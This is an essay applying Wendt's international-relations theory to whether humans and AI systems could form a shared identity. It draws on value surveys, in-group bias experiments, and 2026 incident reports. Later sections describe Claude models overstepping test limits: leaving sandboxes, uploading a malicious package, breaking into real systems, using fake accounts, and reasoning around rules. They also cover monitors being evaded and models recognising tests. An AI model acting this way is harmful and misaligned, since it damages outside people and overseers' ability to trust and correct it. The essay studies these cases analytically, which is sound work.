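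How people picture the threat may explain part of the disagreement. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the countries that automate fastest show high levels of prejudice. The Institute for the Future of Work explains in its summary of their study that automation may turn people against other workers when they experience it as a gradual loss of jobs with no obvious cause, while a robot that visibly replaces a person gives them something to unite against. This is plausible, and it fits Wendt's point that how people describe a danger matters as much as the danger itself. But Xu and colleagues also asked people about robots specifically and still found less willingness to help outsiders, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The evidence does not support a confident claim that AI will bring humanity together.

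Even if it did, that would not help people befriend AI systems. In Jackson and colleagues' account, humans feel closer to each other because robots are the outsiders, so the contrast that unites people also keeps AI systems out of the group. The reported results of these studies don't include any measure of whether people became more hostile to robots. To test common fate between humans and AI systems, researchers would need to present people with a danger to both, such as an attack on the power grid, and then see whether they became more willing to give something up for an AI system that shared it.

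## Homogeneity: how alike humans and AI systems are

Wendt calls the resemblance between parties homogeneity and counts it as another reason for one to identify with the other. Parties can be alike even if they never deal with each other and face no common danger. States are alike in corporate identity because each is a central authority that claims the only right to use force in its territory. They may also be alike in type identity, as two democracies or two monarchies are. Humans and AI systems have very different corporate identities. Their type identities are closer, because language models learn from human writing and pick up much of its language, values and norms.

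### From likeness to friendship

Wendt expects parties that become more alike to start classifying each other as the same kind of thing. This is not yet collective identity, but it helps collective identity form in two ways.

Similarity removes some causes of conflict. In Wendt's view, many wars begin when states carry their domestic arrangements into foreign policy. Capitalist states want open markets and socialist states want closed ones, so they clash even if neither set out to harm the other. As such differences shrink, their interests coincide more often, and each has less reason to think it must look after itself.

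Likeness also has a direct effect. Wendt describes it as "if they are just like us then we should treat them accordingly". Governments have used schools, immigration rules and language policy to create nations whose members see each other as alike. Similarly, existing states required newcomer states to acquire certain domestic features, at first mainly European ones, before accepting them.

Which likenesses count depends partly on convention. Scholars see large differences between presidential and parliamentary systems, but states treat both as democracies. Still, Wendt thinks that people who ignore the facts altogether suffer for it. People could adopt a convention that AI systems are "like us", but it would be fragile if the systems were not like us in ways that matter.

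### Why likeness may not be enough

Wendt doubts that likeness can produce friendship by itself. Every group needs a boundary, so when outsiders come to resemble its members, the members may exaggerate small differences or invent new ones. This need not make the members hostile, particularly if the outsiders show restraint. Parties that are alike also need each other less. A worker and a capitalist depend on each other because they do different things, while two self-sufficient states have no such dependence. He adds that parties can divide up the work after becoming alike, and may find this easier if they already see themselves as one group.

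Wendt's examples are discouraging. Europe's monarchies were very similar, yet fought each other for centuries. Their similarity became a basis for joint action in the Concert of Europe only when they all feared revolution at home. Arab states share a language, a religion and an ideology of unity, but have shown little unity in practice, especially once each had secured its own territory. If those similarities weren't enough to unite Arab states, we shouldn't expect AI systems' fluent English and training on our books to do much to unite them with us.

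### Bodies, copies and borders

No published study appears to have compared the corporate identities of humans and AI systems. The table compares them using some familiar facts, and its last column lists conflicts that the differences could cause.

| | Humans | AI systems | Possible source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | One each, which needs food, air and water | Any suitable computer, or many at once | Land and energy that could support either |
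| Death | Certain, and final | Avoidable as long as somebody keeps a copy | Whether to settle a dispute now or wait |
| Copying | Impossible, and a child takes years to raise | As fast as computers become available | Any rule that counts heads, such as voting |
| Speed | Roughly the same for everyone | Often far faster at reading and writing | How long to wait for human consent |
| Territory | Homes in states with borders | Data centres inside those same states | No line that would keep the two apart |

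AI systems can be copied in a way humans can't, and this difference can create a conflict of interest, much as the differences between capitalist and socialist states did. Democracies give each adult one vote, which works because nobody can quickly create large numbers of adults. If AI systems had votes, whoever could afford the most computers could run enough copies to win every election. People would therefore have good reason to refuse AI systems the vote even if both sides had identical values, and an AI system that wanted a say in its own treatment would have good reason to object.

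Territory matters because it lets rivals in a Lockean culture leave each other alone. France can tolerate a very different neighbour as long as each keeps to its side of the border. Humans and AI systems use the same buildings, power lines and networks, so they would have to agree on many more things than two states do.

These differences also have an advantage, since they are part of why AI systems still need people. Better robots would make humans and AI systems more alike in what they can do, but by Wendt's reasoning the two would then need each other less. The same change could strengthen homogeneity and weaken interdependence.

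### Whose values the models have

Values are easier to compare, because researchers can ask a model the questions that pollsters ask people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 models such questions, querying each one 150,000 times. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international poll, and scored both on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

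Comparing models with countries makes the models look more alien than they are, because a country's score averages over many people, and averages lie closer together than individuals do. Comparing models with individuals is fairer. The leading closed models (those whose weights are not public) were on average 0.98 from the worldwide human mean, while the average distance among people was 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.61 and one small open model was at 0.41, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.51. By this measure, some models resemble ordinary people, while others would be very unusual people. Most of the leading models came closest to a type of person who values novelty, power and independence, and about one respondent in ten fits that type.

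Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that successive versions in the same model family had different value profiles. The likeness between human and AI values is therefore less stable than the likeness between two democracies, because a developer can change it with the next release.

Most of the evidence suggests that the models lean towards the values of rich Western countries. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three models gave more individualist answers than people in the same countries, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models with people in China and the United States, and found that both the Chinese and the American models answered more like the Americans. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude matched local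 people's priorities less well the more a country's culture differed from American culture, although Gemini's match was fairly stable across regions.

How much AI systems resemble "us" therefore depends a lot on who is asking, even within one country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, one answer to someone grieving might appeal to faith and another might not. Preferences varied widely in every country. In English, the 21 models tested nearly always gave secular answers that stressed individual freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

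The models do contain information about other values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked for four answers that reflected diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined models' internal representations of 43 countries and found that countries with similar representations tend to have people with similar values. A model can therefore represent a devout villager's values quite well and still answer like a secular city-dweller. This might help people and AI systems avoid misunderstandings, but it is not homogeneity.

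All these measurements are less reliable than their precision suggests. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed models on a well-known map of the values of 88 countries. Making the prompt friendly or combative instead of neutral moved a model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models. But all ten models that they could place were in the half of the map that stresses self-expression, so the general lean toward self-expression seems real even if a model's exact position is unreliable.

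A deeper problem for our purposes is that a model gives up nothing by answering a survey. We would learn more from what a model does when its values and its task conflict. In their closest test to this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues described stressful situations, such as economic hardship or pressure from a superior, before asking their questions. Concern for other people changed least, which is mildly encouraging, but the models were still only answering questions.

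### How alike the models are to each other

If AI systems are more like each other than like us, homogeneity could unite them and leave humans out. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its main example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

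*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the time-metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, but the rest contained many different images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. The paper also criticises the original study's measure of sameness, which treated two answers as nearly the same if their similarity score was above 0.8. Among pairs that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt, 20–32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Neither study asked people for metaphors about time, and many would presumably have said "a river" too.

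Models' choices between human and AI writing provide stronger evidence. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then read one description of each kind and made a choice, such as which product to recommend, without being told who had written what. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first, and asked for paper abstracts of roughly the same length as the human ones.

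To check whether the AI descriptions were just better, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants choose between some of the same pairs, also without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each group picked the AI-written version.

| | Models, text by GPT-4 | People, text by GPT-4 | Models, text by GPT-3.5 | People, text by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
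| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and small or absent for films. The human figures are rough because there were only six people per category. People could also say they had no preference, which may have made the gap look wider than it is.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recomputed the results from the original data and found little sign that each model simply prefers its own writing. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its popularity with all models would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. An advantage of 5 points would very probably have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can check the figures against the public data. The reanalysis confirms the main result but does not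 replicate it, because it uses the same choices by the same five models, all from 2024 or earlier. In other experiments that Żatuchin reviews, models that judged answers did favour related models, by 3 to 12 points.

AI systems therefore seem to share a preference for AI-written text, which makes them alike in type, but nobody has shown that they see the AI systems that wrote it as "us". This preference would put people who write advertisements alone at a disadvantage to those who use AI. Laurito and colleagues worry that people may have to pay for AI help to get past AI gatekeepers. That would be unfair, and it could create hostility even if no AI system thought of itself as a member of a group.

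### Whether AI agents treat humans as outsiders

In a classic type of experiment, psychologists divide people into arbitrary groups and find that they still favour their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated this with 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played pupils at one school. They split the agents at random into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both recipients about equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first. When the recipients belonged to different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

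The average choice was close to 7 when both recipients belonged to the same group, but fell to between 2.8 and 4.7 when they belonged to different groups, depending on how many points were lost through favouritism. In one table, column 7 gave neither recipient any points, while column 5 gave the agent's groupmate 4 points and took 5 from the other recipient. The average choice there was 4.67, so the agents were willing to lower the combined total to put their own group ahead. Their bias also grew over the rounds.

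In another version, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The bias disappeared, with average choices between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three tables. When the researchers led agents to doubt that the others were human, the bias came back, and in two of the three tables it was at least as strong as between agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the bias only while the model believes the others are human.

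This result is good for people, but it is not what we would expect if likeness led to better treatment. The agents in the other group were copies of the same model, yet they got worse treatment than humans did. The agents may not have known that they were copies, since they were all playing schoolchildren. That role also makes the version with humans hard to interpret, because an agent that has just read that it is a pupil might not think of itself as an AI system facing humans.

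If Wang and colleagues are right, fair treatment of humans depends on an agent's ability to recognise them. An agent that trades or negotiates online often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or another program. But the researchers introduced the doubts that brought the bias back themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary uncertainty would have the same effect. They also tested only one small model.

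The bias probably comes from humans. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Across the 56 models that could simply continue the text, "We are" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 115% higher odds of being negative. In human text of the kind used for training, the figures were 68% and 70%. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions or suit people's preferences generally showed less bias.

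Hu and colleagues also trained older models further on posts by American partisans, which made the bias much worse. When they left out the posts that praised "us" or attacked "them", one model's bias stayed at about its original level or fell below it. AI systems thus learn our habit of taking sides from human writing, along with our better norms, so a model that was less like us in this respect might make a better friend.

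### Whether group bias makes self-help unavoidable

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer has used social identity theory, which grew out of such experiments with people, to defend the realist view that groups are selfish and rely on self-help. If group bias is enough to produce self-help, then humans and AI systems could become rivals just by thinking of each other as "them", even if they had plenty of everything and no conflict of interest.

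Wendt replies that, in the same theory, people who identify with their group stop acting as egoists within it. A state is already such a group, made up of millions of people who will never meet. He sees no reason in principle why identification should stop at the state, because a community of states would only be one more level.

The experiments support Mercer's view that bias begins easily, since a meaningless label was enough to produce it in GPT-4o-mini, as it often is in people. But they don't show that bias has to last, because one sentence about who was in the other group removed it. Jackson and colleagues' studies also support Wendt, because reminders of robots made people more accepting of human outsiders. In the group games reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, people cooperated no less when their group included an AI. Some models have also protected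 a human colleague about as readily as an AI one.

A wider group doesn't always help, though. All 64 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment were supposed to attend the same school, but they still favoured their own half of it. The wider group probably has to matter to its members. "Humanity" mattered to Jackson's participants, but partly because it excluded robots.

Workplaces seem a more promising place to look for a group that includes both humans and AI systems. If people and AI systems in the same hospital thought of themselves as one team, the bias Mercer describes might remain, but it would divide that team from other teams instead of dividing humans from AI systems. That would improve relations between humans and AI, but it would be worse for the world if the teams were armies. Mercer seems right about what tends to happen when nobody tries to prevent it, but wrong if he means that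 it is inevitable.

### When likeness feels like a threat

Wendt's warning that groups defend their boundaries seems to apply to people who meet humanlike machines. In *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) predicted that people would worry about the harm robots could do if the robots seemed too similar to humans. They found that people saw androids, the robots that look most like humans, as the greatest threat to the distinction between humans and robots, which explained why people expected androids to do more damage to humans. The effect came from the robots' appearance and was not explained by whether people thought the robots had minds.

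Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) reached much the same result in *I, Robot*. In three studies, they showed people pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. The more human a robot looked, the more it seemed to blur the line between people and machines, and the more harm people expected from it. Other experiments have found that more autonomous robots also seem more threatening to human uniqueness, so appearance may not be the only factor.

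However, Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which people vandalised humanlike robots less and treated them less harshly than machine-like ones. People also tend to prefer humanlike interfaces. The two sets of findings are compatible, since people can be gentle with a machine and still be uneasy about what it means for humans. Together, they make it hard to say whether a more humanlike AI system would be treated better over the long run.

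It is also unclear how far this applies to language models, most of which have no face. They resemble us in what they write, and people may consider writing more distinctively human than the shape of a head. If so, people could respond to each new AI ability by redefining what makes humans special, which would be an example of the boundary defence Wendt describes. This would do little harm if they merely took more pride in having bodies or raising children, but it would be more serious if they used the new definition to justify treating AI systems badly.

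Developers could try to avoid the threat by making AI systems openly unlike people, for instance by giving them an artificial voice and not having them claim a childhood or a body. Such a system could still share many human values. People would then have a clear boundary between themselves and the system, and less reason to invent one. But they might also find it easier to see the system as a mere thing. In Wendt's account, the outcome depends on how the other side behaves, because a group that trusts the newcomer not to absorb it can more easily acknowledge how much they have in common.

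## Self-restraint by AI systems and how humans could know of it

Interdependence, common fate and homogeneity give a party reasons to identify with another, but they do not remove its fear of being engulfed by the other. Wendt says the fundamental problem in forming a collective identity is creating the trust needed to overcome that fear. He suggests that friendship depends more on respecting each other's differences than on acts of cooperation, though it needs both.

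A party restrains itself if it could override the other but voluntarily holds back. Wendt is more concerned with how states learn of each other's self-restraint than with how it develops. People who deal with AI systems have the same problem of finding out, and several developers and evaluators published evidence on it in 2026.

### Restraint and outside constraint

The traditional remedy for distrust is a third party that can punish both sides, but Wendt sees partial substitutes under anarchy. States may be unable to attack because defence has the advantage, or because both sides have nuclear weapons that neither dares to use. They may also keep rules they don't believe in, because the consequences of breaking them would be too severe. Wendt accepts that such constraints can help trust get started, but a state that relies on them has to keep worrying that the other is looking for a way around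 them.

Developers constrain AI systems in similar ways. They run the systems in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside, and use other programs to check what the systems do. For example, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person.

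Some of those models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic later checked whether a monitor it uses in one of its products would have stopped them. The monitor would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. When Anthropic reran parts of the two incidents with the monitor on, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. The monitor would probably have constrained both models, but only Opus 4.7's response gives any reason to hope that it would behave well if the monitor failed.

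Constraints also hide the evidence that people need. A system with no internet access can't show that it would leave other people's computers alone, and a system too weak to do much harm can't show that it would refrain from doing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was low. In a review for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. A large country has much the same reason not to fear a small one, and that reason no longer holds if the small country grows.

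In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

### Habitual compliance

Wendt describes three ways in which states learn that others will restrain themselves. The slowest is through habit. As a state gets used to keeping a rule, other states watch it do so and notice whether its leaders complain about the rule in speeches. Eventually they conclude that it does not want to break the rule and would not do so given the chance.

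Self-restraint is hard to verify because a party with bad intentions also has reason to behave well while others are watching. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people think an AI system is equally likely to be restrained or unrestrained. A restrained system complies with the rules 99% of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. An unrestrained one complies 95% of the time when it knows people are watching and 50% when it thinks they aren't. People observe the system ten times, and it complies every time.

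If the system knew it was being observed, each observation multiplies the odds of self-restraint by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Ten observations multiply the odds by 1.51, which raises people's confidence that the system is restrained from 50% to only 60%. If the system thought it was unwatched, each observation multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and ten raise confidence to 99.9%. The table adds two cases in which an unrestrained system sometimes suspects that people are watching.

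| How often an unrestrained system suspects observation | How often it complies | Confidence after ten compliant observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 60% |
| Nine times in ten | 90.5% | 71% |
| Half the time | 72.5% | 96% |
| Never | 50% | 99.9% |

Further observation raises confidence only slowly. If a system always knew it was being observed, it would take 112 compliant observations in a row to reach 99% confidence in it. A single violation would cut the odds to a fifth of their previous value, and it would take about 39 more compliant observations in a row to restore them.

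These figures assume that the observations are independent, which is doubtful for AI systems. Runs of one model use the same weights, so a model that passes a test once will probably pass a nearly identical test again. If passing once guaranteed passing every time, ten unwatched observations would be no more informative than one, and confidence would reach only 66%. Observing a model in varied situations is therefore much more informative than observing it in many similar ones.

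Developers try to make tests look real so that a model will behave as it would in ordinary use. As models get better at recognising tests, the developers' evidence moves up the table. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor. But according to the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, it also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The test scores alone can't show whether the model really behaves better or is just better at recognising when it should. Anthropic's risk report likewise lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

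### What happened on real systems

The incidents of 2026 are useful evidence because the models had real opportunities to do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of them on July 30. In September the company added a fourth and published a much longer analysis.

In all four incidents, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly, so it did have access. Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and when that failed it found a free email service. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos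 5 used a password leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

Throughout the incidents, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet it saw was a simulation. Anthropic's July account accepted that the model believed this and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

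Anthropic tested the model's stated belief by restarting it from points in the record and editing the evidence it saw. With stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence, without the surrounding story, to fresh instances of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to the belief that let it continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences if that belief was wrong.

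Unlike the unrestrained system in the worked example, which behaves better when it suspects a test, Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse because its reasoning treated everything it encountered as part of a test. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the task and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The rates may therefore overstate what the models would do on systems they recognised as real, though Mythos 5's record shows that recognition can take a long time.

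The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected the test.

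Anthropic's September results give the training explanation some support. When the company added more alignment training, models produced less of this self-serving reasoning in a test they had not trained on. In ordinary programming tasks, the share of runs in which the model tried to leave its sandbox fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1. But these were simulations too, and the newer model may have noticed that, so both explanations may be partly true.

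The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, were much less serious, but they come closer to what Wendt means by habit. Some happened in the company's everyday use of Claude. The models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, but a party that routinely works around small rules gives others little reason to expect it to respect large ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, so it constrained the models there instead of trusting them to restrain themselves.

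Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe as the four. In those four, it found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. These findings fit poorly with the view of AI systems as enemies waiting for a chance to do harm. But Wendt's account covers only whether the other side wants to engulf us or would do so opportunistically. Mythos 5 broke into the security company, apparently only to finish its exercise. People need to know both that an AI system has no wish to harm them and that it will take care not to.

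### Internal constitution

Wendt's second route is faster because the restraint exists before the parties meet. States tend to carry their domestic habits into foreign policy. Democracies settle disputes at home by argument and law, and they are strongly disposed to deal peacefully with each other. Because they already have the norm, they only need to reveal it through how they act abroad. Wendt believes, on weaker evidence, that something similar is true of advanced capitalist states.

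The nearest equivalent in an AI system is the character its developer has trained into it, together with the written principles behind the training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document of such principles, called Claude's constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight over its other values, including its wider ethical views, during the current period of AI development. Claude may openly refuse to do something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way. Anthropic also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help with weapons that could kill on a mass scale, but it mostly explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them.

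Parts of the constitution address Wendt's question directly. It asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It also asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence available to them, even if Claude is sure of its own good intentions.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024 and places more weight on authority. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models and then from users. Under the spec, the model should not pursue goals of its own, such as preserving itself or gathering resources. A system that fully matched this description would have little to restrain and would be closer to a tool than to a party in Wendt's sense. Under Anthropic's approach, the AI system is more of a party that people could befriend, but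 they have to trust the system's judgment.

Both documents differ from a democratic constitution in how outsiders can check whether they are followed. A president who wants to start a war may have to persuade a legislature, and foreigners can watch the argument. Courts and voters can enforce the rules against the government. An AI model has no internal equivalent of the legislature, courts or voters. Anyone can read the principles, but they describe what the developer wants, and the model's weights may not conform to them. For example, Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning and concluded too easily that a situation was unreal, although Anthropic had published the constitution, which warns Claude against both, months before it released the model.

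Democratic restraint also has limits that may apply to AI systems. Democracies have been peaceful mainly towards each other, and several fought colonial wars. Developers train AI systems above all to serve the companies and users who give them instructions. The 2026 incidents harmed people outside that relationship, such as the programmers who installed the package. A system might therefore show restraint towards its own users but be careless with everyone else.

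Wendt's theory doesn't support the general claim that restraint learned in training is an outside constraint rather than the system's own. He expects states to adopt many norms under pressure and to accept them as right only later. He also counts Japan's constitutional limits on using force as self-restraint, although American occupation officials drafted that constitution. The limits are Japan's own because the Japanese kept them for decades after the occupation ended. Humans, too, learn restraint partly through an upbringing they didn't choose.

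A better test is whether the restraint holds where nobody enforces it and the system has a reason to drop it. The evidence about Mythos 5 is not encouraging. Anthropic's classifiers flagged roughly 2–3% of its training episodes because the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, it reasoned that the tests would not check, and in another 13% it found a loophole that kept to the letter of the rule. A state that reasoned like this would be complying because of the penalty, and its neighbours would be right to worry about what it did when there was none. But the model seems to have kept to the rules, or at least not argued its way around them, in the great majority of episodes.

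Even restraint that passed this test would depend on the developer, so people who trust an AI system's character are also trusting whoever can retrain it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simulation based on the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did so. A developer can change a model's restraint in private, whereas Japan would have to amend its constitution publicly to lose its own.

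### Self-binding

A party with neither a long record nor a reassuring constitution can still use Wendt's third route, self-binding, which means visibly accepting a sacrifice or limit without asking for anything in return. Ukraine did this when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, as did the Soviet Union when it withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. Soviet reformers had understood that their country's own conduct helped cause the hostility it faced, and they hoped to leave the West with no excuse for fearing the Soviet Union.

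Wendt thinks self-binding can succeed in hostile or very unequal relationships, where a strong party has little reason to return a weak one's favours. This makes it a natural candidate for AI systems, which depend on people for everything. No published study appears to have tested self-binding by AI systems, so the options in the table are inferences from Wendt's definition.

| What the system could give up | What people would see | What weakens the signal |
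|---|---|---|
| Success in a task that it could complete only by breaking a rule | An honest report of failure | Its training may have rewarded such reports |
| Passwords and access that it no longer needs | The change in its permissions | Another copy may still have them |
| The privacy of its reasoning | A full written record | The writing may not match what drives its actions |
| Spare computing time | An unspent budget | It may not value the time |
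| The ability to copy itself | Locked storage for its weights | A copy may already exist elsewhere |

A sacrifice is convincing only if a party with bad intentions would not find it worth making. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestrained system could gain 3 by abusing people's trust but would have to give up 5 to win that trust. Faking restraint would then leave it 2 worse off. But if a thousand copies run from the same weights, people who trust one will probably trust them all. One copy could give up 5, and the copies together could gain 3,000. The sacrifice would then be convincing only if it grew with the number of copies, or if people trusted only the copy that made it.

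Retraining also makes it hard to tell what an AI system loses by restraining itself, whereas everyone could see that Ukraine was losing something when it gave up its weapons. Hao and Ho found that a short round of training could change which losses a model resisted, so a developer could produce a system that readily gives up its computing time because it has no use for it. The gesture might also be the developer's idea, in which case it is evidence about the developer. The next version of the system need not show the same restraint.

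Because AI systems can be copied, people can check their acts of restraint in a way that states have never been able to check each other's. In one of the 2026 incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic that was attacking real systems identified them as real and immediately abandoned its task without being told to. If a state had done this, we would have only the one event to go on. Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same record, and most of the time it continued the attack. The company concluded that the stop may have been lucky. A visible act of restraint by an AI system is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though people can test how weak by rerunning the system.

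A system also needs a way to hold back. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Being unable to abort doesn't excuse the break-in, since the model could have stopped acting. But a test that gives a model no way to abort is a poor test of restraint, and it would take developers little effort to let models stop and report that a task is impossible.

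Wendt adds that self-binding makes sense only for a party that doesn't expect to suffer badly for it. Ukraine, for example, gave up its nuclear weapons in return for Russia's promise to respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. An AI system with something to lose would have similar grounds for doubting human promises. It might also conclude that showing people its reasoning only makes it easier for them to find and remove whatever they dislike.

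### Whether intentions can be known at all

The political scientist Dale Copeland doubts that any of these routes removes the basic problem. In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000), a review of Wendt's book, he argues that Wendt gives too little weight to uncertainty about others' present and future intentions. A state with aggressive plans has good reason to act like a friend until it is ready, and a sincerely peaceful state may have a different government in ten years. Prudent leaders have to allow for both possibilities, however friendly the relationship has become.

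Wendt's book contains a reply to realists who argue this way. He admits that we can't read minds, but says that people correctly infer each other's intentions most of the time, even those of strangers, and that society would be impossible if they didn't. Shared culture exists largely to make this possible. Officials in the Bahamas know each morning that the United States will not conquer them that day. They know that it will restrain itself, and don't think that something is deterring it or that it has again calculated that an invasion wouldn't benefit it. It would be irrational for them to plan on any other basis.

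The example is persuasive because the United States could have taken the Bahamas on any day for generations, with nobody nearby strong enough to stop it, and did not. This gives the Bahamians thousands of observations from the bottom row of the worked example's table. People have no comparable record for AI systems, which have rarely been in a position to overpower anyone. Most of what we know about their restraint comes from tests or from situations in which people could easily have stopped them.

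People have some advantages over Wendt's states in judging the other side's present intentions. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, rerun its decisions and examine the activity inside its network. The 2026 incidents show the limits of this access. Anthropic had better access to Mythos 5 than any government has had to a rival's thoughts, yet for about six weeks it publicly maintained a view of the model's beliefs that it later gave up.

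Reading a model's reasoning can even make its conduct harder to judge. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that no one could get hurt. When the company showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%, so this model's actions were a better guide than its stated beliefs.

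Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes, but the methods are immature. Anthropic's studies of this activity in Mythos 5 gave only weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a change of priorities for the company's interpretability team, which does this research. Explaining completely how a model works has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

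Copeland's objection therefore holds for present intentions for now, though better tools could weaken it in a way he had no reason to expect for states. Even so, people need not assume the worst, because how sure they need to be depends on what they stand to lose. In the version of Salib and Goldstein's game in which each side relies heavily on the other, people do better to hold back unless they put the chance of an attack above 80%, so even the 60% confidence from ten watched observations would be enough. In the original game, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so no amount of confidence would justify holding back.

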